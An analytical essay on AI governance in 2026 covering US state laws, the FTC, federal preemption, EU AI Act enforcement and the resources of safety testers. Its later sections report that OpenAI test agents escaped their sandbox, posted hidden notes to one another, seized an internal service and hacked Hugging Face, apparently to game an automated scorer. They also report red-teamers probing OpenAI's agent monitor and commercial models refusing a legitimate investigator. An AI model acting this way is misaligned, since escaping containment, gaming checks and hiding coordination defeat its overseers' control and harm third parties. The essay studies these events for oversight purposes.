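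These dates are progress for an agreement that began without any. But the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor may start without knowing what to measure a company against. Because the standards are internal, six auditors could also each apply a different test, and then a clean report on Meta and a critical one on Google would not show which company was safer.

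The force is a poor substitute for an independent regulator. Its leaders have other full-time jobs, and Trump can replace them. Kahn reports that Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives before he joined. Officials have not announced that the force can fine a company or stop a release, so they would probably have to use an export-control letter again if a company seriously breached the accord.

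### California, New York and Illinois

State laws impose some of the legal duties that the accord lacks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to state officials. In both states, the main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

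The 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example performs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so it would need roughly 145 days to reach 10²⁶. Only a few companies worldwide could afford a training run that large.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
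| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. A company could comply by publishing a weak safety framework and following it. The duty to report incidents is more useful because it gives officials facts that a company might prefer to hide and lets them compare developers.

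The fines are tiny for companies of this size. By the end of the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year, or $1 million about every 18 minutes. A company would worry more about the lawsuits and bad publicity that might follow a proven violation.

Illinois has gone further with a law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Developers also hire their own auditors under the White House accord, but they have no legal duty to do so. California has passed legislation under which the state will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. Under the accord and the Illinois law, auditors may be too eager to please the developers that hire them. California's approach addresses this weakness because such auditors would risk being removed from the state's list.

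None of these duties appears to apply to a company because it makes chips, rents out computing power or runs a model hub. Google has to comply because it trains Gemini, not because it owns a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The state laws do not require a cloud company to tell anyone when an unknown start-up rents a huge cluster. SB 53 also sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but that would add a new owner of infrastructure without supervising the existing ones.

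Nvidia's position shows how much depends on the threshold. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. If Nvidia trained its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 20 trillion tokens, an invented figure, and used every parameter for each token, the total would be

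6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵

That is about a seventh of the threshold, so Nvidia could own the world's main model hub and sell most of its AI chips without having to file a safety framework, unless it also trained a much larger model. Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards would normally be exempt from the main duties too, because the revenue threshold excludes almost everyone except large companies.

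Federal rules do cover chips and data centres, but for export control rather than safety. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Officials enforcing the rule need to know who uses the chips, as a safety inspector would. But they would be checking whether the customer was Chinese, so an American company training a dangerous model in Texas would not concern them.

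### The FTC's safety inquiry

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects the FTC to demand documents and testimony from executives. The investigation is separate from the agency's earlier study of cloud partnerships and from the Justice Department's inquiries into Nvidia.

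The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive and unfair business practices that does not mention AI. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them, for example if a company claims to monitor its models constantly but often does not. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems and exposed patients' records, the patients could hardly have avoided the harm. The FTC would still have to show that the company's conduct was unfair, and courts have little experience applying that test to cases where an AI agent broke in without being told to.

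This law could also give the accord some force. If a company announces that an independent auditor has approved its controls when none has, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Companies can reduce that risk by promising little, which may be why many commitments are vague.

Ferguson's roles are hard to reconcile, since he leads the FTC, which is investigating the companies, and is also a vice chair of the force that works with them to implement the accord. He has warned that companies may use safety concerns to get rules that keep competitors out. That concern is reasonable, but an inquiry into past conduct cannot give developers a clear standard for their next model. The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings by early December.

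### Federal preemption without a federal law

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. Much of the argument in Washington was about whether such a law should override, or "preempt", state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

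Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

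In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version. The Justice Department and xAI had sued over the original, but no court had ruled yet. The executive branch can therefore weaken a state law through pressure, even if its legal argument would eventually fail. However, the administration's opposition has not stopped the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so, like the state laws, it would leave out chip makers, cloud companies and hubs. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state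 laws stand.

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, wants a single national standard because different state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That is a good argument about laws on chatbots or age checks, but a weak one about SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties exempt small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to a proposal to block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

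Anthropic also privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers, and the draft leaked. It would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It would also give the government the power to block dangerous models, but critics warned Ramzanali and Lenhart's readers that the threshold was so high that officials might never use it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. In June it complained, with good reason, that the government had stopped its models without a fair legal process, but a company that helps write that process can also make it too hard to use.

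Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their leaders have promised investigations of AI companies and of Nvidia but have not agreed whether a new committee should handle AI. Trump can still veto their bills. Until a federal law passes, officials who want to stop a dangerous model quickly may have to use the same disputed export powers as in June.

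## The EU AI Act: rules written early and enforced from August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's test results, examine the model, have it withdrawn and fine the developer, all under published rules. European officials therefore don't have to use export law to stop a dangerous AI model. It took more than five years to put these powers in place.

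### From proposal to power

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because the same model can choose applicants, mark exams and write malicious software, and the draft set no separate duties for their developers. Lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models before reaching a deal in December 2023. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

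| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Political deal, including general-purpose models | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 87 |

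The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models five years and three months after the Act was proposed. Lawmakers had added those rules late. The rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 draft, will apply 16 months after the Commission gained that power.

For a year, developers had duties under the Act but the Commission could not fine them, because *Article 113, EU AI Act* delayed the article on fines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before that year ended. A group representing small technology companies called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. At its recent growth rate, the world's AI computing power increases about ninefold in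 the two years between the Act's entry into force and its enforcement.

### Which models face the strictest duties

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. *Article 53*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what every provider must do: keep technical documentation for regulators, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

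Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 20,000-chip cluster from earlier examples would pass that number in about 15 days, a tenth of the time it would need to reach the threshold in the California and New York laws.

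A model could easily fall between the two thresholds. Training a 120-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, using every parameter for each token, would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is far too low for the state laws but high enough for Europe's strictest duties. With 13 trillion tokens, the total would be about 9.4 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply, though the model might be nearly as capable. A model that used only a tenth of its parameters for each token would also stay below the European threshold, at about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations for the full 20 trillion tokens.

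The Act has some protection against this kind of error. The Commission can add a smaller model to the group, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong there. The Commission can also change the threshold without proposing a new law, and is reviewing it now. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers need less computing to build a dangerous model, but computing has also become cheaper, which is a reason to raise it because more unremarkable models now pass 10²⁵.

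Providers in the stricter group must test their models, including through organised attempts to misuse them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). They can follow a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, that Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and that Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance in another way.

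The Act may not cover a model that a company never sells. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. One scenario that worries Cotra is a developer keeping its best model to itself. European officials might then have no clear right to examine the model until the developer decided to release it.

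### What the Commission can do to a developer

If the European Commission suspects that a model would help users attack hospitals' computers, it can first use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can request access to the model and its source code.

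If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the provider reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It may well know about a model in time to do this, because providers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. But providers can release a model without the Commission's permission and without waiting for an evaluation to finish.

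The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the $30 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in early 2026, 3% would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. That is a serious penalty, but it equals only 11 days of sales. A company racing to release a model could gain more than that by skipping a month of tests, and the fine would deter it even less if it thought the Commission would probably not find out. Losing access to the European market would be a stronger deterrent.

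The Act's process is better than the one Anthropic faced in June 2026. A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, and a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The process may also be slower, though Article 93 does not clearly require a finished evaluation before a withdrawal, so the Commission might be able to act within days. It has not yet tried. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

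### Postponing the high-risk rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk uses were due to begin. It delayed those rules by 16 months and the rules for regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year. The duties of general-purpose model providers did not change.

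The official justification for the delay is that the technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. A company that makes recruitment software would have had to guess what compliance meant, pay for the work, and perhaps pay again once the standards appeared. Large companies can afford that more easily than small ones, so keeping the original date could have increased concentration.

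But the delay also leaves job applicants and patients with less protection because governments and standards bodies missed their deadlines. And it may never end for some products, because the rules exempt a high-risk system already on the market until its maker significantly changes the design. The European Union explains in the preamble that selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type. A company that sells its first copy of a CV-screening program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

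The delay in standards justifies applying the rules later, but it doesn't justify this larger exemption. Lawmakers could have required every system that reached the market after 2 August 2026 to comply by December 2027. Instead, they gave companies 16 more months to put exempt products on sale.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their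 training data or joined informal talks with the office.

The safety questions followed incidents in which AI agents left their test environments. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test such models itself.

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the 2026 amendments, a company can decline a simple request about an AI system, but anything it does tell the AI Office must be accurate. Under Article 91, which covers models, the provider cannot decline and "shall supply the information requested".

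On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had not established that any had broken the law. Arab 48 says the replies were about safety and security, which doesn't fit Mondaq's account. If Mondaq is right, most of the companies that received the first requests had to answer questions about copyright, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

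The AI Office has also given outsiders ways to report problems, including a tool for whistleblowers. A bank that builds a service on another company's model, for example, can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules. The channel could be valuable because such customers may notice a defect that the provider left out of its documentation.

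Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had called for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". After four months, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, restriction or formal model evaluation under these powers. It is too early to call enforcement a failure, given how long competition investigations take. But the Commission also has a political reason to hesitate. After it fined Google under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

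### What clouds and hubs have to do

All of these powers apply to model providers. The Act gives Microsoft duties for models it develops but none for renting servers to OpenAI, and it gives Nvidia none for selling chips. Providers must document how much computation they used in training, but Article 91 does not let the Commission check OpenAI's figure against Microsoft's usage records. The Act therefore does not require the independent evidence that Heim and colleagues wanted from cloud companies.

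The Act reaches infrastructure indirectly. A provider in the stricter group has to protect its model's physical infrastructure, even if someone else owns the building. OpenAI would presumably need security guarantees from its cloud companies, but it would still hold the legal duty and face the fine for neglecting it.

Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies a model, tools or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. A cloud company that supplies a hosted model for a hospital's diagnostic software would probably need such an agreement, but it is less clear whether a company that only rents out the servers would. The 2026 law adds fines for breaking this rule, but the rule doesn't apply until the other postponed duties do.

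Marciniak points out that some organisations using high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. He observes that the data, documents and expertise they need may be spread across several layers of contracts. So a public hospital could be legally required to assess a system without being able to inspect the model behind it. Written agreements should help, but a small software company will find it hard to negotiate good terms with Microsoft or Google.

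Model hubs have even fewer duties under the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model to a repository, rather than the repository's owner, as the model's provider, so Hugging Face does not have to evaluate the models that others upload. Article 25's duty to make written agreements does not cover free, open-source tools such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, though this exemption does not extend to general-purpose models.

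Developers of open models are exempt from preparing the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model. They qualify if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and they publish its weights, its design and information on how to use it. A model whose licence forbids commercial use would not qualify. All developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Models with systemic risk never qualify, so if one of Nvidia's Nemotron models passed the threshold, Nvidia would have to document it fully even though it gives the model away.

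The exemption is reasonable for small models, since outsiders can test the weights. It is harder to justify for models just under the threshold, because outsiders cannot tell from the weights what safety tests the developer ran or what it learned from those tests.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is almost 5 × 10²⁴. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who uploads the altered version usually has no provider's duties, and neither does the hub that hosts it.

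The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, does apply to hubs. A hub must let people report illegal content and must explain its removal decisions. Because it shows files to the public, it must also let users appeal. It can become liable if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly. Cloud companies also have to handle reports, but outsiders are unlikely to see, let alone report, a customer's private training run. Neither kind of company has a general duty to search for illegal content.

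These rules depend on whether content is illegal rather than how dangerous it is. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Hugging Face will probably have to remove such a system if someone reports it. The ban's effect on a bare model file is less certain because the ban covers AI systems. A model that gives excellent advice on breaking into networks is generally legal, so Hugging Face can leave it online.

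The Digital Services Act places stronger duties on very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including a yearly assessment of systemic risks and an independent audit. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably well below the threshold even if many Europeans visit without an account. If it reached Delangue's goal of 100 million, it might qualify. The number of users is a poor measure of the danger, since one download by a criminal could matter more than a million by hobbyists.

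Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would change supervision in one small way. The 2026 law has the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervise most systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's developer. If Hugging Face offered a chat service that ran on Nvidia's Nemotron, a national authority would normally supervise it before the sale and the AI Office afterwards. The AI Office could then examine the model and the service together, but it would have no new power over Nvidia's chips or the other models on Hugging Face's hub.

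### What the early start achieved

The two halves of the AI Act support different conclusions about early regulation. Lawmakers wrote the high-risk rules before most people had used a chatbot, then postponed them because the standards and authorities were not ready. They wrote the rules for AI models after ChatGPT had exposed gaps in the draft, and the Commission could enforce them 32 months after the political deal. The early start helped mainly because lawmakers could add a chapter to a law already in progress, which was probably faster than starting from nothing in 2023.

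Before its first emergency, Europe also had a list of duties, a scientific panel and a legal way to withdraw a model, while American officials had to improvise. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that the most advanced providers must address. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July showed that those risks were real. The Act did not prevent it, but the Commission could question developers within weeks of gaining its powers.

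Adding the missing duties for infrastructure is harder than fixing a badly chosen threshold. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by itself, but it would need a new law to require cloud providers to keep records or hubs to test their most popular models. That need not take five years. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendments in November 2025, and lawmakers adopted them in less than eight months. But those amendments mostly delayed or simplified duties, and companies would resist new ones much harder. Even at the same speed, a law proposed in January 2027 would not pass until about September, by which time Nvidia expects to own Hugging Face.

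## Whether safety testers have the access and resources to keep up

Officials can make little use of a power to inspect AI models if they don't know that anything has gone wrong, or if they lack the time and skill to find out why. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Both companies and a team of outside researchers later published accounts of the incident, which make it a useful case for judging how much outsiders can learn about a frontier developer, and how soon.

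### Eight weeks from first sign to explanation

Developers usually run such tests in a sandbox, a group of computers that should have no open connection to the internet. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its safeguards on, and a more capable research model that it never intended to release.

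The first signs came in May, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. During training, agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving notes for one another on an internal service. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw agents doing this and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar behaviour in a hacking test, but those on call saw no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It shut the service down, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests two days later.

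The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but states that the company did not know which model the system used. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. The next day, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, contacted Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

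It then invited in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI.

| Step | Who took it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From seeing the agents' notes to finding the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI | about 8 weeks |
| From the end of the break-in to the first public disclosure | Hugging Face | 3 days |
| From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's | OpenAI | 5 days |
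| From OpenAI's disclosure to an agreement on an outside investigation | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | 8 days |
| From that agreement to published findings | METR and Redwood | 4 weeks |

Only OpenAI could take the slowest step. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

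### Whether it mattered that Hugging Face was independent

Hugging Face's independence from OpenAI probably brought news of the break-in out sooner. OpenAI first disclosed the agents' secret message board on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was ten weeks after its staff had first seen agents exchanging notes. The public heard about the break-in at Hugging Face, a separate company, within three days. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the break-in was more serious than anything in May and Hugging Face had users to warn. OpenAI might also have disclosed the break-in voluntarily, since its own alert on 19 July did not come from Hugging Face.

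Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would leave the hub separate from OpenAI but owned by another AI developer. If an Nvidia model broke into the hub during a test, the same executives would be responsible for both the model and the hub. If OpenAI's agents broke in, Nvidia would have to accuse one of its largest customers to report it.

Hugging Face also benefited from not having to rely on commercial models when it investigated the AI attack. It first sent records of the attack to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. If a few companies had controlled every capable model, Hugging Face would have needed one of them to make an exception.

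### What a public body could have done

If a regulator had received a report whenever agents escaped from a test environment, it would have heard about OpenAI's agents in May. It could then have required OpenAI to monitor its tests as closely as its products. OpenAI later ran its product-monitoring system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. In early July, a regulator could have kept the hacking tests switched off until an outside engineer had checked the repairs.

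After 16 July, the most urgent question was whose agents they were. Few developers have models this capable, so an official with the power to question them could have contacted them all in an afternoon. OpenAI would not have known the answer yet, but being asked might have led it to search its records sooner.

No authority clearly had these powers at the time. California's SB 53 was in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The European Commission could not yet fine anyone, and its powers may not cover a model that is never sold. Voluntary testing before release would have missed the research model for the same reason.

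### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI and the outside researchers agreed on terms on 29 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

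OpenAI (2026) said in July that its models broke in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not stop an agent from attacking the scorer.

The researchers could reach this conclusion because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning and let them speak with nine of its researchers. Their first visit was meant to last two days, but after they pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data. Both times they revised their report substantially.

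OpenAI still decided what the investigation would cover. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the later attack on its own systems. The researchers could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, though the researchers say it removed nothing else important without an explanation in the report.

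The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already said what a thorough investigation requires. Investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators could interview staff and read most of the records. They could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the training data, which was outside the agreed scope.

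METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also acknowledges that the investigators were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from asking for outside help again, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the editing. The investigators stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But a public investigator with legal access would not have had to consider whether the wording of a finding might affect the next invitation. One commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to the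 report by calling for a law to give AI investigators access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

### Three public bodies compared

The public testers closest to this work are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the EU AI Office, and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department.

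| | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million | Comes from the European Commission |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | Commission officials, who also work on AI policy and research |
| Power over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information, evaluate models and have them withdrawn |
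| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can require access by law |

The UK figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October. Spread over three years, that would raise its yearly budget by about 60%. The government also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The new unit could investigate incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but if developers can refuse to hand over records, it may have to wait for an invitation, as METR did. The government was still examining stronger legal protections when it outlined its plans, according to WAM's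 *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

In the United States, safety testers' lack of independence is as much a problem as their lack of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says officials at the centre have had to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments. It still examines unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Private testing may help developers fix flaws, but outsiders can't tell whether officials found any or whether anyone acted on them.

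Congress could give the centre more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would provide $20 million a year, but that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million and cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason. He proposed $100 million in an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre needed.

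Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the US centre has strong technical staff, but that neither federal officials nor AI companies have to listen to them. It adds that the system cards (published safety reports) for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that the US centre found. AISI has no power over AI companies either, so its better results probably owe more to money, staff and good relations with those companies.

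Europe's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack, but it has not announced a formal evaluation of any model. Its total staff and budget are a poor measure of its testing capacity because much of its work is unrelated to testing.

### A budget that Big Tech spends in an hour

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. That is about 8,000 times the combined annual budget of AISI and the US centre, which is roughly $90 million. AISI's budget is about eight times the US centre's.

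This ratio is only a rough measure of need. The investment pays for data centres that also serve advertisements and store companies' files. And the cost of testing depends more on the number of new models than on the number of chips that run them. If Microsoft installs twice as many chips to serve the same model, testers don't have to examine it again.

The cost of actual investigations is a better guide. METR's three-person team used about $400,000 of computing in six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, or $67,000 a day. The total is 4% of the US centre's yearly budget and less than 1% of AISI's, so either could pay for the computing to investigate an occasional incident without help from the company involved. Continuous work at that daily rate would use up the US centre's whole budget in 150 days, even without paying any salaries. The Hugging Face incident was unusually complicated,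 though, so routine tests should cost less.

Testers also need money for their own security. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended limits during evaluations at two outside testing partners. If governments give more organisations access to models with the safeguards off, they will also have to pay for computers that can contain those models.

### Seven weeks at the top

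Epoch AI's capability index combines many tests into one score. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leader changed 17 times, and the median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. A tester who starts work on the day of release therefore typically has that long before another model takes the lead.

Suppose a review takes t days, the tester gets access s days before release, and the model stays in front for T days. The share of its time in front during which the public can read the review is

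1 − (t − s)/T

or zero if the result is negative. With T at 49 days, a four-week review that starts on release day is available for 43% of that time, but a ten-week review comes too late. If the developer gives access 30 days early, as President Trump's June order allows, the four-week review is ready at release and the ten-week review is available for 18% of the model's time in front.

Detailed reviews can take ten weeks. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a report on the risks of its models, with a section on the risk of AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) published a review of that section on 8 May, about ten weeks after the end of February, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to the newer and more powerful Claude Mythos Preview.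 When Anthropic issued another report in August, METR published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November.

A late review can still be useful because people keep using a model after a more capable one comes out, and the model's successor may share its flaws. Narrower tests are much faster. One METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. Public testers can keep up too, since AISI's findings appear in the system cards that developers publish when they release a model. In July, OpenAI cited AISI's work as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, complex cyberattacks. AISI had measured that ability, but its tests could not show what OpenAI's agents were doing inside the company.

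More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. The Hugging Face attack depended on hundreds of agents working together, which testing one agent at a time would probably not have predicted.

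### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. These evaluators could examine a model during training and internal use, which would help with dangers that arise long before release.

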